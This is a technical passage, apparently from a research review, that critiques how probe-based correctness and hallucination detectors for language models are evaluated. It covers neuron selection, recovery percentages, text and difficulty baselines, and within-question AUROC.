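A recovery percentage compares two probes, so it depends on how researchers build the reduced one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Use only the training data to choose which neurons, directions or tokens to keep.
2. Either fit new weights on the reduced input, or keep the full probe's weights and drop the missing terms.
3. Tune the weight penalty separately for each newly fitted probe. A penalty that suits 50 inputs may be far too weak for 4,000.
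4. Score both probes on the same test outputs.

Choosing a probe's inputs by their performance on the test outputs can make noise look like a signal, as can choosing a layer that way. Among 14,336 independent neurons that carry no information about correctness, the one that best separates 50 correct outputs from 50 incorrect ones will have an AUROC of about 0.74 on those outputs by chance, after a sign reversal if necessary.

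Refitting a probe on a subset of neurons measures how well someone could predict correctness from that subset alone, while freezing the weights measures how much the original probe relies on it. The frozen result matters to anyone who wants to explain or shrink an existing detector. Suppose neurons A and B always have the same value, and the full probe puts all its weight on A. If a researcher keeps only B and freezes the weights, every output gets the same score, and chance-corrected recovery is 0%. If the researcher refits the probe on B, recovery is 100%.

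### Selected and random neurons

Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward block, which expands the hidden state into a longer list of numbers and then compresses that list back to the original size. Researchers usually call each number in the longer list a neuron. Llama 3.1 8B has 14,336 neurons in each of its 32 layers, about 459,000 in total.

Vankadaru and colleagues ranked the neurons in one layer by how well each separated false from correct medical answers on its own. They trained probes on the top-ranked neurons and on random sets of the same size. The probes on top-ranked neurons did better mainly with fewer than about 50 neurons. By about 300 neurons, the two kinds of probe performed alike, and both did best between 300 and 750. At the best setting, the probes on top-ranked neurons outperformed those on random neurons by only 0.002 to 0.007 AUROC.

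They don't say whether they ranked the neurons separately within each training fold. If they didn't, the selected sets had an unfair advantage. This wouldn't affect the finding that a few hundred random neurons are enough, because the random sets don't use the ranking.

It is less clear what information those random neurons carry. The test combines four datasets, and BioMistral-7B's error rate on them ranges from 4.5% to 61%, so a neuron that responds to a question's format can help predict errors by indicating which dataset the question came from. For PMC-LLaMA-7B, the AUROC on the combined datasets was 0.767, but probes trained and tested on a single set of exam questions scored 0.59 to 0.60.

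Derogar Odolou, Nazari and Salehi (2026), in *NeuroActiSep*, ran a similar comparison on general-knowledge questions, with neurons from all layers. They ranked each neuron by the gap between its average contributions on correctly and incorrectly answered questions, measured at the last token of the prompt. To choose the neurons, they used 8,000 examples built from CounterFact, a collection of simple facts. Cross-validation on those examples gave these AUROCs for linear probes:

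| Input | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-ranked neurons | 0.825 | 0.738 | 0.753 |
| Random neurons, average of 50 draws | 0.829 | 0.753 | 0.768 |
| Lowest-ranked neurons | 0.507 | 0.515 | 0.520 |
| Final-layer hidden state | 0.797 | 0.727 | 0.736 |

Every probe had roughly 4,000 inputs, the same number as the hidden state has. At that size, random neurons did slightly better than selected ones, possibly because a ranking that considers neurons one at a time picks many that duplicate each other. The lowest-ranked neurons were close to chance, so the signal isn't everywhere. Some of those neurons may vary too little to be useful, so the team also tested low-ranked neurons that vary a lot, and these scored 0.57 to 0.60.

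To test smaller sets of neurons, they kept the neurons chosen on CounterFact but refitted the probe's weights on two other question sets, TriviaQA and TruthfulQA. This shows whether the same neurons also work for new questions. If they had kept the old weights too, a low score could have come from either the neurons or the weights.

Most of the selected neurons were in the upper layers, so a random draw from the whole model would differ in both its layers and its neurons. Derogar Odolou and colleagues therefore drew 250 random sets for each set size from 4 to 256, with the same number of neurons from each layer as the selected set. On TriviaQA, the selected neurons beat the random average at every size for all three models, with the largest lead in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, they beat it at sizes up to 64 neurons for Mistral and up to 128 for Llama, but at no size for Qwen.

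Beating the average of the random sets is a fairly weak result, because up to half of the sets could still score higher. A stricter test is to count how many of the 250 random sets match or beat the selected one.

### How few neurons are enough

These results seem to conflict with *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which reports that fewer than 0.1% of a model's neurons can reliably predict false answers. Gao and colleagues trained a logistic probe with an L1 penalty, which sets most weights to exactly zero, and kept the neurons with nonzero weights. The training data came from 1,000 questions that the model answered correctly ten times out of ten and 1,000 that it got wrong every time.

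On TriviaQA, the selected neurons classified 70% to 84% of answers correctly across six models, compared with 56% to 68% for the same number of random neurons. The selected neurons made up 0.035% of the neurons in Mistral 7B, or about 160, and 0.002% in Llama 3.1 8B, or about nine. Selection also helped at these set sizes in the other two studies. So a few well-chosen neurons and a few hundred random ones can both predict errors.

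Gao and colleagues don't compare their selected neurons with a probe on all the neurons, so their results don't show what percentage of the full probe's performance the selected neurons recover. In one of their 24 comparisons, the selected neurons were less accurate than random neurons. On questions about things that don't exist, Llama 3.1 8B's selected neurons were 43.1% accurate, compared with 50.6% for random neurons and the 50% expected from guessing.

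An L1 probe keeps fewer neurons when its penalty is stronger, so the number it keeps doesn't measure how many carry the signal. Vankadaru and colleagues used an L1 penalty on a single layer, and their probes kept 1,619 to 3,806 neurons. Gao and colleagues chose their penalty partly to find neurons they could suppress without damaging the model's other abilities.

### Prediction, location and cause

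When a probe on a small set of neurons recovers most of the full probe's performance, those neurons are sufficient for prediction, but the signal isn't necessarily located there. To show that it is, researchers would also have to remove those neurons, refit a probe on the rest, and find that the new probe does much worse.

The random sets suggest it often wouldn't. A random 500 of the 14,336 neurons in a BioMistral layer include fewer than two of the top 50 on average, yet they predict errors about as well as any selected set.

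The rankings are also unstable. Vankadaru and colleagues measured neuron activity in two ways, and the two top-50 lists shared only one to four neurons, depending on the model. The best probes built on the two measures differed by about 0.005 AUROC or less. Lee, Seo and Lim (2026), in *The Hallucination Signal Is a Mean Shift*, ranked the individual numbers in the hidden state and found that only 4 of the top 20 were the same across five cross-validation folds. If many neurons carry overlapping information, small changes in the data determine which of them rank highest.

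A probe's success at predicting errors doesn't show that the neurons it uses cause them. To test that, researchers have to change the neurons and see whether the answers change. When Vankadaru and colleagues did this, changing the selected neurons shifted the model's output by 0.012, compared with 0.008 for random neurons, a difference that could be due to chance. Targeting the selected neurons showed no significant advantage in any of 16 combinations of model and dataset, though some of these tests were weak because they included fewer than 50 wrong answers.

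When Gao and colleagues multiplied their neurons' activations by factors from 0 to 3, larger factors generally made models more likely to accept false premises, give in to a user's doubts and follow harmful instructions. This intervention provides evidence that the neurons affect how compliant a model is, which high prediction accuracy could not have established.

### One direction or many

A probe can also be limited to a few directions in the hidden state. Lee and colleagues tested this with three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and three datasets. The models read correct and incorrect answers supplied by the datasets, so the probes detected false text and not the models' own mistakes. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the nine combinations:

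| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Projection onto the difference in means | 0.834 |
| Linear discriminant analysis with shrinkage | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression, no penalty | 0.928 |
| Logistic regression, tuned penalty | 0.952 |

Lee and colleagues say that shrinkage discriminant analysis closes about 73% of the gap between a one-dimensional and a full classifier. This is a PGR with 0.834 as the floor and 0.952 as the ceiling:

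$$\frac{0.920 - 0.834}{0.952 - 0.834} = 0.73$$

The share of performance that one direction recovers is a different quantity from this, though its value is similar, at 74% (0.334/0.452). Lee and colleagues report 78% because their denominator uses the result without a penalty, 0.928. On the same chance-corrected scale, shrinkage discriminant analysis recovers 93%.

The term "one-dimensional" is also misleading here, because every linear probe reduces the hidden state to one number. The methods use different directions, because discriminant analysis adjusts the difference in means for the variation within each class.

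The difference in means and discriminant analysis both score outputs by projecting onto a single direction, but they can weight neurons differently. For example, two independent neurons might each have an average value that differs by 1 between correct and incorrect outputs. If the first has a variance of 1 within each class and the second a variance of 9, the difference in means still weights them equally, which gives an AUROC of 0.67 for normally distributed values. Discriminant analysis divides each difference by the variance, so the noisier neuron gets a ninth of the other's weight and the AUROC rises to 0.77.

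With about 4,000 dimensions, the covariance matrix has around 8 million distinct entries. Lee and colleagues had between about 3,300 and 16,000 training examples to estimate them from. Shrinkage makes the estimate more stable by mixing it with a simpler matrix:

$$\Sigma_\lambda = (1-\lambda)\,\hat\Sigma + \lambda\,v I$$

Here $\hat\Sigma$ is the covariance estimated from the data, $v$ is the average variance and $I$ is the identity matrix. The method reduces to the difference in means at $\lambda = 1$ and to ordinary discriminant analysis at $\lambda = 0$.

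Lee and colleagues conclude that the gap mostly reflects the difficulty of estimating covariance, not a nonlinear pattern that a more complex probe could exploit. The 73% can't be used to distinguish these explanations, because its floor and ceiling are both linear methods. Their better evidence is that a small neural network came within 0.002 AUROC of the tuned logistic probe in all nine combinations.

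### Removing a direction

When Lee and colleagues removed the difference-in-means direction from the hidden states and refitted the probe, AUROC fell to 0.499. This result follows from how logistic regression works, so it doesn't prove that the signal lies along one direction. Removing that direction makes the two class averages equal. When all weights are zero, the slope of the training loss is proportional to the difference between those averages, so it is also zero. The fit therefore stays at zero weights, and every output gets the same score.

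The other directions can still be useful. In the two-neuron example, each neuron is informative on its own. Removing the difference in means leaves the first neuron's value minus the second's, which has the same average in both classes. This remaining direction can't separate the classes alone, but combining it with the removed direction cancels some of the noise and raises AUROC from 0.67 to 0.77. The same mechanism can explain how directions that are useless alone help raise Lee and colleagues' result from 0.834 to 0.952.

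Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) similarly point out in *The Confidence Manifold* that removing one direction is enough to make a linear probe fail, whether the signal has one dimension or eight. They are discussing their own removal tests, in which AUROC fell to between 0.48 and 0.51.

To count dimensions, they used partial least squares, which picks directions one after another by how strongly each varies with the correctness label. They tested 11 models on TruthfulQA, again with supplied answers. With one direction, AUROC ranged from 0.718 to 0.927 across the models. Every model's AUROC peaked with between 2 and 8 directions, then fell. For GPT-2, it rose from 0.718 with one direction to 0.758 with three, then fell to 0.621 with 32.

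The drop in score with 32 directions must come from fitting the probe, because those directions include the best three and so can't contain less information. Cho and colleagues instead conclude that the correctness signal occupies only 2 to 8 dimensions, reasoning that more directions wouldn't otherwise lower the score. But their logistic probe on GPT-2's whole 768-dimensional hidden state scored 0.80, higher than on any of the smaller subspaces.

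Lee and colleagues also got better results from the whole hidden state (0.952) than from two partial-least-squares directions (0.910) or five (0.941). With 200 or fewer training examples, however, three directions did better than the whole hidden state, while with 500 or more the whole hidden state did better. The best number of directions therefore depends on how much data researchers have and how they fit the probe. In both studies, the difference in means accounts for most of the probe's performance, but neither study gives a fixed number of dimensions that accounts for the rest.

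Cho and colleagues also report that 25 labelled examples recover 90% of the full-data AUROC on GPT-2. The 90% is the raw ratio of 0.69 to about 0.77. Subtracting the chance AUROC of 0.5 from both scores lowers the recovery to about 71%.

A direction that works on supplied answers may fail on a model's own answers. In a small test with Qwen2.5 7B, Lee and colleagues applied their difference-in-means direction to the model's own answers and got an AUROC of 0.477. A correctness probe would need a separate direction fitted on the model's outputs, and these recovery figures may not hold for it.

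### The first part of an answer

In *Geometric Signatures of Reasoning*, Masoomi, Bazzaz and colleagues (2026) tested how early a probe can predict whether a model's own solution to a maths problem will be correct. They used 43 problems from the easiest level of the MATH500 benchmark and 43 from the hardest, and collected three solutions to each from three sizes of Qwen2.5.

Their probe treats the hidden states as a path. It compresses each one to 15 numbers and then summarises the path by its average position, spread, start, end and speed. This gives 77 features for a logistic regression. All solutions to a problem stay on the same side of the training–test split. The percentages in this table are chance-corrected recovery:

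| Model | Whole answer | First 20% | Recovery | First 64 tokens | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 100% | 0.88 | 100% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 77% | 0.80 | 86% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 95% | 0.84 | 85% |

The start of a solution shows how hard the problem is, so a probe could achieve high recovery here without detecting whether the model's reasoning will succeed. The 7B model solved 96% of the easy problems and 48% of the hard ones, so a score that only recorded "easy" or "hard" would have an AUROC of about 0.80. For the 1.5B model it would be about 0.84, higher than the probe on the first 20% of the answer and almost as high as the probe on the whole answer.

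The 20% figures also can't describe a detector that runs while the model is writing, because the answer's final length isn't known yet. The first 20% ends at token 60 in a 300-token answer but at token 240 in a 1,200-token answer.

A relative cutoff can leak the answer's final length into the probe. One of Masoomi and colleagues' features is average velocity, which is the distance between the first and last hidden states in the window divided by the number of steps. The number of steps is a fixed fraction of the final length. If longer answers are more often wrong, the probe could benefit from the final length, which isn't yet known at that point in the answer.

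A fixed budget such as 64 tokens avoids this, but some answers end before they reach it. Suppose 30 of 100 answers end within the budget, and 27 of those 30 and 35 of the other 70 are correct. If researchers drop the short answers, the share of correct answers falls from 62% to 50%, and the number of correct–incorrect pairs falls from 2,356 to 1,225. The AUROC then describes a different set of answers, probably harder ones. If researchers keep the short answers, 30 of the "early" probe's inputs are complete answers.

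Either choice can be reasonable, but the full probe has to be scored on the same answers. It also helps to report how many answers had already finished. For a tool that stops unpromising answers early, only the unfinished ones matter, because stopping a finished answer saves no computation.

### Why recovery can exceed 100%

A probe with more inputs could always match a smaller one by giving the extra inputs zero weight. But it has to learn its weights from limited data, so its score can underestimate what the full input allows. In *Intention Collapse*, Vera reports a training AUROC of 1.00 and a test AUROC of 0.57. With a full probe that weak, even a reduced probe that barely beats chance could recover more than 100% of the full probe's performance.

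A simple model shows how this happens. Take $p$ independent neurons, each with a variance of 1 within each class, and $n$ training examples per class. Let $D$ be the separation between the classes, in standard deviations, along the best possible direction. A difference-in-means probe estimates each neuron's class difference with an error variance of $2/n$. These errors add to the length of the weight vector without helping to separate new outputs, so the separation on test data is roughly

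$$d'_{\text{test}} \approx \frac{D^2}{\sqrt{D^2 + 2p/n}}$$

On the training data, the errors look like signal, and the apparent separation is about $\sqrt{D^2 + 2p/n}$.

With $D = 2$ and perfect weights, AUROC would be 0.92. Suppose there are 80 training examples per class and 4,000 neurons, of which only 500 carry signal. The full probe's training AUROC is 1.00, but its test AUROC is about 0.61. A probe on the 500 informative neurons reaches about 0.76 on test data, a recovery of around 235%. The full probe does worse because it also fits weights for the other 3,500 neurons, and errors in those weights lower its test AUROC.

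A better-tuned full probe reduces this effect. Lee and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.933 with a probe on 200 numbers in the hidden state. Measured above the chance level of 0.5, this recovers 101% of the performance of their full probe trained without a penalty (0.928) and 96% of the performance of the one with a tuned penalty (0.952).

Vankadaru and colleagues' results change in the same way. Their main full-layer probe used an L2 penalty, which makes weights smaller but rarely zero. They also trained the L1 probe on all the neurons in the layer, and it did better in all four models. This is the chance-corrected recovery of 500 random neurons against each full probe:

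| Model | 500 random neurons | Full layer, L2 | Recovery | Full layer, L1 | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral-7B | 0.807 | 0.769 | 114% | 0.804 | 101% |
| Meditron-7B | 0.789 | 0.782 | 102% | 0.800 | 96% |
| PMC-LLaMA-7B | 0.763 | 0.739 | 110% | 0.766 | 99% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.859 | 0.815 | 114% | 0.854 | 101% |

So most of the apparent advantage of using fewer neurons arose because the full probe was poorly fitted. The random neurons still recover nearly all of the performance, which supports the claim that the signal is redundant.

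Recovery also depends on the type of classifier. On TriviaQA with Qwen2.5 7B, Derogar Odolou and colleagues' linear probe scored 0.742 on about 4,000 selected neurons and 0.720 on the final-layer hidden state, a recovery of 110%. But a small neural network scored 0.839 on the same hidden state, and the linear probe on selected neurons recovers only 71% of that performance. The small network scored 0.833 on the selected neurons, a recovery of 98%. To measure the effect of the reduced input alone, both probes need the same type of classifier.

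## Predicting correctness from text, difficulty and output confidence

Simple facts about a question or answer also predict correctness, without any of the model's internal activations. Long prompts, unfamiliar topics and hard questions tend to produce more errors, so a probe that detects any of these will have an AUROC above 0.5 even if it can't tell whether a particular answer is right. For Masoomi and colleagues' 7B model, a score based only on whether a question was easy or hard would have had an AUROC of about 0.80.

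Researchers can treat each simple predictor as another reduced input and compute its chance-corrected recovery, the share of the probe's above-chance AUROC that it matches. If a baseline using only surface text features recovers 90% of a probe's above-chance performance, most of that performance could have come from those features, so the AUROC alone is weak evidence that the probe detects anything else. The probe may still rely on other features.

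### Length and other text features

Prompt length is one of the simplest baselines. In Di Cicco's study of programming tasks, it had an AUROC of 0.657 against the probe's 0.881, so it recovered 41% of the probe's margin over chance (0.5). He also fitted more flexible classifiers to prompt length (a random forest, gradient-boosted trees and a small neural network), but they did no better, scoring between 0.642 and 0.657.

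The choice of classifier matters more when there are several text features, such as the eleven that Subhnil and colleagues used. For their 4-billion-parameter model, the probe scored 0.814. Gradient-boosted trees on the text features scored 0.778, a recovery of 89%, while logistic regression on the same features scored 0.755, a recovery of 81%. The probe was a small transformer with 15.5 million parameters, so comparing it only with a linear text baseline would have understated how informative the text is.

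The comparison may also understate what the hidden states contain. Because of a mismatch in how the team stored token positions, the probe often received a hidden state from earlier in the text than intended. For about half of the solutions, the state meant to represent the last step came from an earlier step. The team didn't repeat the test with corrected positions.

In another of their tests, text beat hidden states. Using incorrect solutions, they tried to separate problems that the model had almost no chance of solving from problems where it went wrong partway through. They built twelve baselines from the question, the written solution, lengths and token probabilities, and used the highest-scoring one for comparison. For the 8-billion-parameter model, that baseline scored 0.666 and a classifier on the hidden states scored 0.646. A classifier on transcoder activations, which re-express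 the input to each feed-forward block as a much longer list of numbers, most of them zero, scored 0.721. Choosing the best of twelve baselines by test score slightly inflates the baseline's score through luck, which makes the comparison stricter for the classifiers.

### Removing a known variable

Another approach, called residualisation, is to remove a variable such as length from the hidden state and see how much of the probe's performance is left. For each dimension of the hidden state, Di Cicco fitted a straight line that predicts its value from the number of tokens in the prompt, then subtracted the prediction. Suppose the line for one dimension is $2 + 0.01 \times \text{tokens}$. A 300-token prompt has a predicted value of 5, so an actual value of 5.5 becomes 0.5. He fitted the lines on the training tasks only and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe scored 0.842, retaining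 90% of the original probe's performance above chance.

So the probe doesn't depend on a linear measure of prompt length. But residualisation only accounts for variables that researchers measure and include. The programming tasks come in easy, medium and hard tiers, and Di Cicco did not control for difficulty tier, so a probe that only estimated each task's difficulty might still have scored well.

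Subhnil and colleagues controlled for more variables and removed their effects from the probe's score instead of its inputs. They regressed the score on solution length, problem difficulty rating, problem source, answer length and whether the answer is a number, and kept only the part that these five variables didn't predict. For the smaller model, AUROC fell from 0.814 to 0.729, so 73% of the performance above chance remained.

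If researchers remove a variable from a probe's inputs and retrain, the new probe can compensate by relying more on other dimensions. If they instead remove the variable from the finished score, they evaluate the probe as it was originally trained. Refitting a probe on fewer neurons differs from freezing its weights in a similar way.

Residualisation can also remove too much. Suppose a model writes long, usually wrong solutions when it fails to follow a problem, and one dimension of its hidden state encodes this failure. That dimension is the kind of error signal a researcher hopes to find, but it also correlates with length, so removing length removes part of the signal. The 0.729 is therefore the AUROC of whatever was not linearly related to those five variables, rather than of a pure correctness signal.

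### Benchmarks that contain the answer

Sometimes a benchmark's labels can be predicted from its wording alone. *PARALLAX* (Hussain and Kantarcioglu, 2026) tested 22 ways of detecting false answers on six datasets and up to twelve models. In four of the datasets, the prompt contains both a correct answer and a false one. The paper's text baseline represents the false answer and the reference answer as vectors of word frequencies, with rare words counting more, and measures the angle between them. Without using hidden states, it scored 0.98 on general questions from HaluEval, 0.89 on legal questions, 0.71 on medical ones and 0.69 on TruthfulQA. On the other two datasets, where models wrote their answers freely, it scored about 0.50.

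This baseline needs the reference answer, which nobody has when using a detector on new questions, so it can't serve as a competing detector. It is useful as a warning about the dataset, because an internal method that scores 0.95 on HaluEval might be detecting only differences in wording.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu go further and treat a method's signal as explained by wording if its AUROC is within 0.05 of the text baseline's. Similar AUROCs aren't enough to show that, because two scores can both reach 0.70 by ranking different pairs correctly. Combining them would then do better than using either alone.

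A text baseline that scores 0.50 doesn't rule out other shortcuts. On HaluBench, one of the two datasets with freely written answers, the best two probes reached 0.91. HaluBench covers several domains, and a probe could raise its score by recognising those where errors are common. Testing this would require a baseline that uses topic and length rather than similarity to a reference. On RAGTruth, the other such dataset, all 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57.

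### Output confidence

Language models assign a probability to each token they write, and these probabilities give a confidence score that doesn't require access to hidden states. For a three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5, the product is 0.36. Longer answers tend to have smaller products, so the product partly reflects length. Its cube root, 0.71, is the geometric mean of the three probabilities, and this mean can be compared across answers of different lengths.

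Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, compared a length-adjusted confidence score with linear probes on 500 TriviaQA questions. The probes read the hidden states at the end of the prompt and at the first four tokens of the answer. In this table, the "best probe" is the highest-scoring of those five positions, and the recovery column shows confidence as a percentage of that probe's performance above chance:

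| Model | Answers correct | Best probe | Confidence | Recovery | Probe before the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 13.2% | 0.677 | 0.645 | 82% | 0.619 |
| Pythia-160M | 9.6% | 0.583 | 0.575 | 90% | 0.481 |
| Pythia-410M | 21.0% | 0.668 | 0.711 | 126% | 0.631 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 33.3% | 0.726 | 0.749 | 110% | 0.663 |
| GPT-2 XL | 29.3% | 0.705 | 0.730 | 112% | 0.658 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 43.8% | 0.660 | 0.761 | 163% | 0.603 |
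| Qwen2.5-7B | 64.1% | 0.671 | 0.752 | 147% | 0.630 |

Output confidence predicts correctness better in all five models with at least 410 million parameters and slightly worse in the two smallest. Roy and colleagues say it does better in six models, by up to 0.157, but in their results it does better in five, by at most 0.101.

The comparison isn't entirely even. Confidence uses every token of the answer and needs no training, while the probe uses nothing after the fourth token and was trained on only about 400 questions. Picking the best of five positions helps the probe, however. Even with these differences, confidence did better than the probe in the larger models on finished answers to trivia questions.

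Output confidence can be a weak baseline. On Kirin's logic puzzles, it did barely better than chance over the first 48 tokens and far worse than the probe. There are several confidence scores, including the probability of "yes" when the model judges its own answer, so a weak result from one doesn't mean the model's outputs contain no signal.

The probe can still make a prediction earlier than output confidence can. The last column shows its AUROC before the model has written anything, when there are no answer probabilities to average. For the four models above a billion parameters, this AUROC is 0.603 to 0.663, or 39% to 69% of what confidence achieves once the answer is complete. That could be enough to decide whether to look something up before answering.

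Roy and colleagues also argue that the signal in some larger models is strongest at the end of the prompt, but their evidence is thin. The best probes for these models score 0.04 to 0.06 higher than the probes at the end of the prompt, so some later position or other layer did better. They say the drop from the end of the prompt to the fourth answer token in Pythia-1.4B ($p = 0.012$) survives the Holm correction, but with seven models the corrected value is 0.084, above the usual 0.05 threshold.

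Two other methods can also predict correctness early. A confidence score based on the first output token is available at the same time as the probe's prediction, because the model has computed that token's probabilities by the end of the prompt. A classifier that reads the question can make a prediction even earlier. In *No Answer Needed*, such a classifier beat the hidden-state direction on TriviaQA for all six models. Roy and colleagues tested neither method, so their study doesn't show that early warning requires hidden states.

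### Question difficulty

Even a probe that reads part of the answer can get a high AUROC just by picking up on how hard the question is.

In *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, Bulut (2026) tested how well difficulty alone predicts correctness. The data were 192,315 published solutions by the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 to 91,573 maths problems. Bulut predicted whether each solution was correct from the share of the model's other solutions to the same problem that were correct. This proxy for difficulty uses neither the problem's text nor the solution's, and for 92% of the problems it is calculated from only one other solution. Its AUROC was 0.873 on the maths problems and 0.917 on 64 multiple-choice science questions with 256 answers each from Llama 3.3 70B.

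This proxy requires graded answers to a question, so nobody could use it on a new one. But it shows that an AUROC of 0.87 is possible with no information about the particular solution. Bulut notes that published AUROCs for probes on reasoning models range from 0.79 to 0.95, mostly without a baseline for difficulty.

To see why the usual AUROC can't separate the two kinds of information, he splits the correct–incorrect pairs by whether both answers belong to the same question:

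$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \lambda\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{within}} + (1-\lambda)\,\text{AUROC}_{\text{between}}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the share of pairs that come from the same question. With one answer per question, $\lambda$ is zero. With several, it is still small. If $Q$ questions have the same number of answers each, $\lambda$ is at most $1/Q$, or 0.8% for 128 questions. Even if a probe then went from random to perfect at comparing answers to the same question, the pooled AUROC would rise by less than 0.004, as long as its comparisons between questions stayed the same.

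### Within-question AUROC

Within-question AUROC controls for difficulty by comparing correct answers only with incorrect answers to the same question, then averaging over questions. A score that depends only on the question gives both answers in each pair the same value, so its AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong don't contribute, because they have no pairs of correct and incorrect answers, so the result describes questions of intermediate difficulty. It also depends on how researchers average across questions. Suppose the probe correctly ranks the only pair for one question and 15 of the 25 pairs for another, which has five correct and five incorrect answers. The plain average of the two AUROCs is 0.80, but weighting by the number of pairs gives 16 out of 26, or 0.62.

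Bulut's proxy itself can't serve as a reference here. If two of four answers to a question are correct, each correct answer has one correct answer among the other three, while each incorrect answer has two. The proxy therefore ranks every incorrect answer above every correct one, which gives a within-question AUROC of 0. The same artefact lowers the chance level when researchers pool scores from leave-one-out cross-validation.

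To apply the measure to a real probe, Bulut rebuilt one from a 2025 paper by Joey David, which had reported an AUROC of 0.84 after only four tokens of reasoning. He used 128 maths problems with 256 solutions each from a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. The pooled AUROC came from eight solutions per problem, and the within-problem AUROC from all the solutions to 22 problems that the model sometimes solved and sometimes didn't. He weighted those problems by their number of failures:

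| Tokens written | Pooled | Within problem | Within problem, centred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.849 | 0.496 | 0.490 |
| 16 | 0.586 | 0.495 | 0.486 |
| 32 | 0.561 | 0.525 | 0.556 |
| 128 | 0.548 | 0.515 | 0.524 |
| 512 | 0.547 | 0.497 | 0.521 |

After the model has written four tokens, the probe matches the published result when answers to different problems are pooled, but it does no better than chance when comparing answers to the same problem. The difficulty proxy scored 0.981 on the same pooled test, far above the probe. The probe's pooled score also falls quickly as the model writes more. Bulut attributes this fall to the latest hidden states, which reflect the problem at first but do so less as the model continues.

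A within-problem score near 0.5 could mean that the probe never learned to compare solutions. A probe trained on many problems mostly learns differences between problems, because they account for most of the signal. So Bulut later trained another probe after subtracting each problem's average hidden state, which leaves only the differences between solutions to the same problem. This centred probe's score starts at 0.490 and peaks at 0.556 after 32 tokens, so the hidden states contain some information about individual solutions, but on average very little.

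Three of the 22 problems were exceptions. Probes trained separately on each had AUROCs of 0.78 to 0.92 after four tokens. These problems account for only 84 of the 2,178 failures. In two of the three, the failed solutions were four to six times shorter than the successful ones, which suggests that the model sometimes skipped the reasoning and that the probes could detect this from its first few tokens.

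Kirin's probe on the first 48 tokens of logic-puzzle answers did much better, ranking 54 of 73 pairs correctly for a within-question AUROC of 0.740. If the pairs were independent, the 95% interval would be about 0.64 to 0.84, which is clearly above chance but wide.

Difficulty can't explain this score, but the timing of the answer might explain part of it. The probe did best on pairs where the incorrect answer would go on to state its conclusion first. It may be detecting that the model is about to answer too soon, much as in two of Bulut's exceptional problems, rather than detecting a flaw in the logic. Such a probe would still be useful for stopping bad answers early, but it would miss errors in answers the model reaches more slowly.

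The two studies also differ in how much of the answer the probe sees. Kirin's model could write at most 448 tokens, so 48 tokens are a substantial part of an answer. Reasoning models like the one Bulut used can write thousands. Kirin's result was also limited to one type of puzzle and one model. The same test was inconclusive on GSM8K and with a second version of his model.

Bulut predicts that a within-problem test would also substantially lower the probe performance reported by Zhang and colleagues, but he hasn't tested this. They probe the end of an intermediate answer, after the model has written it, so their probe can use more information than one limited to the first few tokens.

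### Another model's hidden states

Researchers have to think of text features in advance, and difficulty ratings are crude. The hidden states of a different language model describe the same question in much more detail.

In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach and colleagues compared self probes, which predict a model's correctness from its own hidden states, with external probes, which predict it from another model's hidden states. On the full test sets, self probes had no clear advantage. This may be because models tend to get the same questions right, so an external probe can do well by detecting whether the model it reads from will succeed.

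They therefore also compared the probes on questions where the models disagreed. Among these, self probes did better on factual questions but not on mathematics. This is plausible, because models have memorised different facts, while a hard maths problem is probably hard for most of them.

The disagreement test is harder on external probes than it might seem. Suppose models A and B answer 1,000 questions. Both are right on 600 and wrong on 200, only A is right on 100, and only B is right on 100. Suppose also that we predict whether A is right using an external score that is always high when B is right and low when B is wrong. The score is high for 600 of A's 700 correct answers and low for 200 of its 300 errors, so its AUROC is the average of 0.857 and 0.667, or 0.76.

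On the 200 questions where only one of the models is right, A is correct exactly when B is wrong. The same external score then ranks every pair the wrong way round and gets an AUROC of 0. It is as informative as before, but selecting the disagreements has reversed its relation to A's correctness. A new probe trained only on disagreements could learn to reverse the sign and get an AUROC of 1. A gap between self and external probes on this subset therefore depends partly on which questions the external probes were trained on.

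Testing on disagreements is fair for checking whether a model's hidden states contain something specific to that model, but it doesn't fairly estimate how much better a self probe would be in use. In this example, disagreements make up only a fifth of the questions, and finding them requires grading both models' answers. To estimate the benefit in use, it is better to test on all the questions and check whether the self probe improves on the external one when both are available.

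Kirin fine-tuned an external language model to predict correctness from the text of the answer's first 48 tokens, the same tokens his probe covered. It did about as well as the probe, including when comparing answers to the same question. So even a within-question AUROC of 0.740 doesn't show that the information is available only inside the model that wrote the answer, since much of it is also in the visible text.

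### Testing what a probe adds

A test of added value trains one predictor on the baseline features and another on those features plus the probe, then compares their AUROCs on the same test outputs. It can detect information that comparing separate scores would miss. In Kirin's results on GSM8K, surface features measuring length and token confidence scored 0.731, and hidden states scored 0.745. Combining them raised the score to 0.797, so each had information that the other lacked, even though the surface features alone recovered 94% of the hidden states' margin above the chance score of 0.5.

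Kirin later found that the reference answer had affected where he cut the text in this experiment, so these figures don't measure how well anyone could predict correctness. They still show that a probe isn't necessarily redundant when recovery is high.

The result also depends on what the baseline includes. For the logic puzzles, Kirin ran a similar test on the text before the final-answer line, with a baseline of length, token confidence and whether the answer hit the token limit. Hidden states added 0.111 on 680 questions and 0.095 on a new set of 599. When he added the lengths of the required proof and the prompt to the baseline, the gain barely changed on the first set, at 0.106, but fell to 0.032 on the new set, with a 95% interval from −0.031 to 0.098. He also predicted correctness from the first 48 tokens of answers to 1,164 harder questions. There, hidden states added about 0.05 to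 a baseline with question features, and the interval also included zero.

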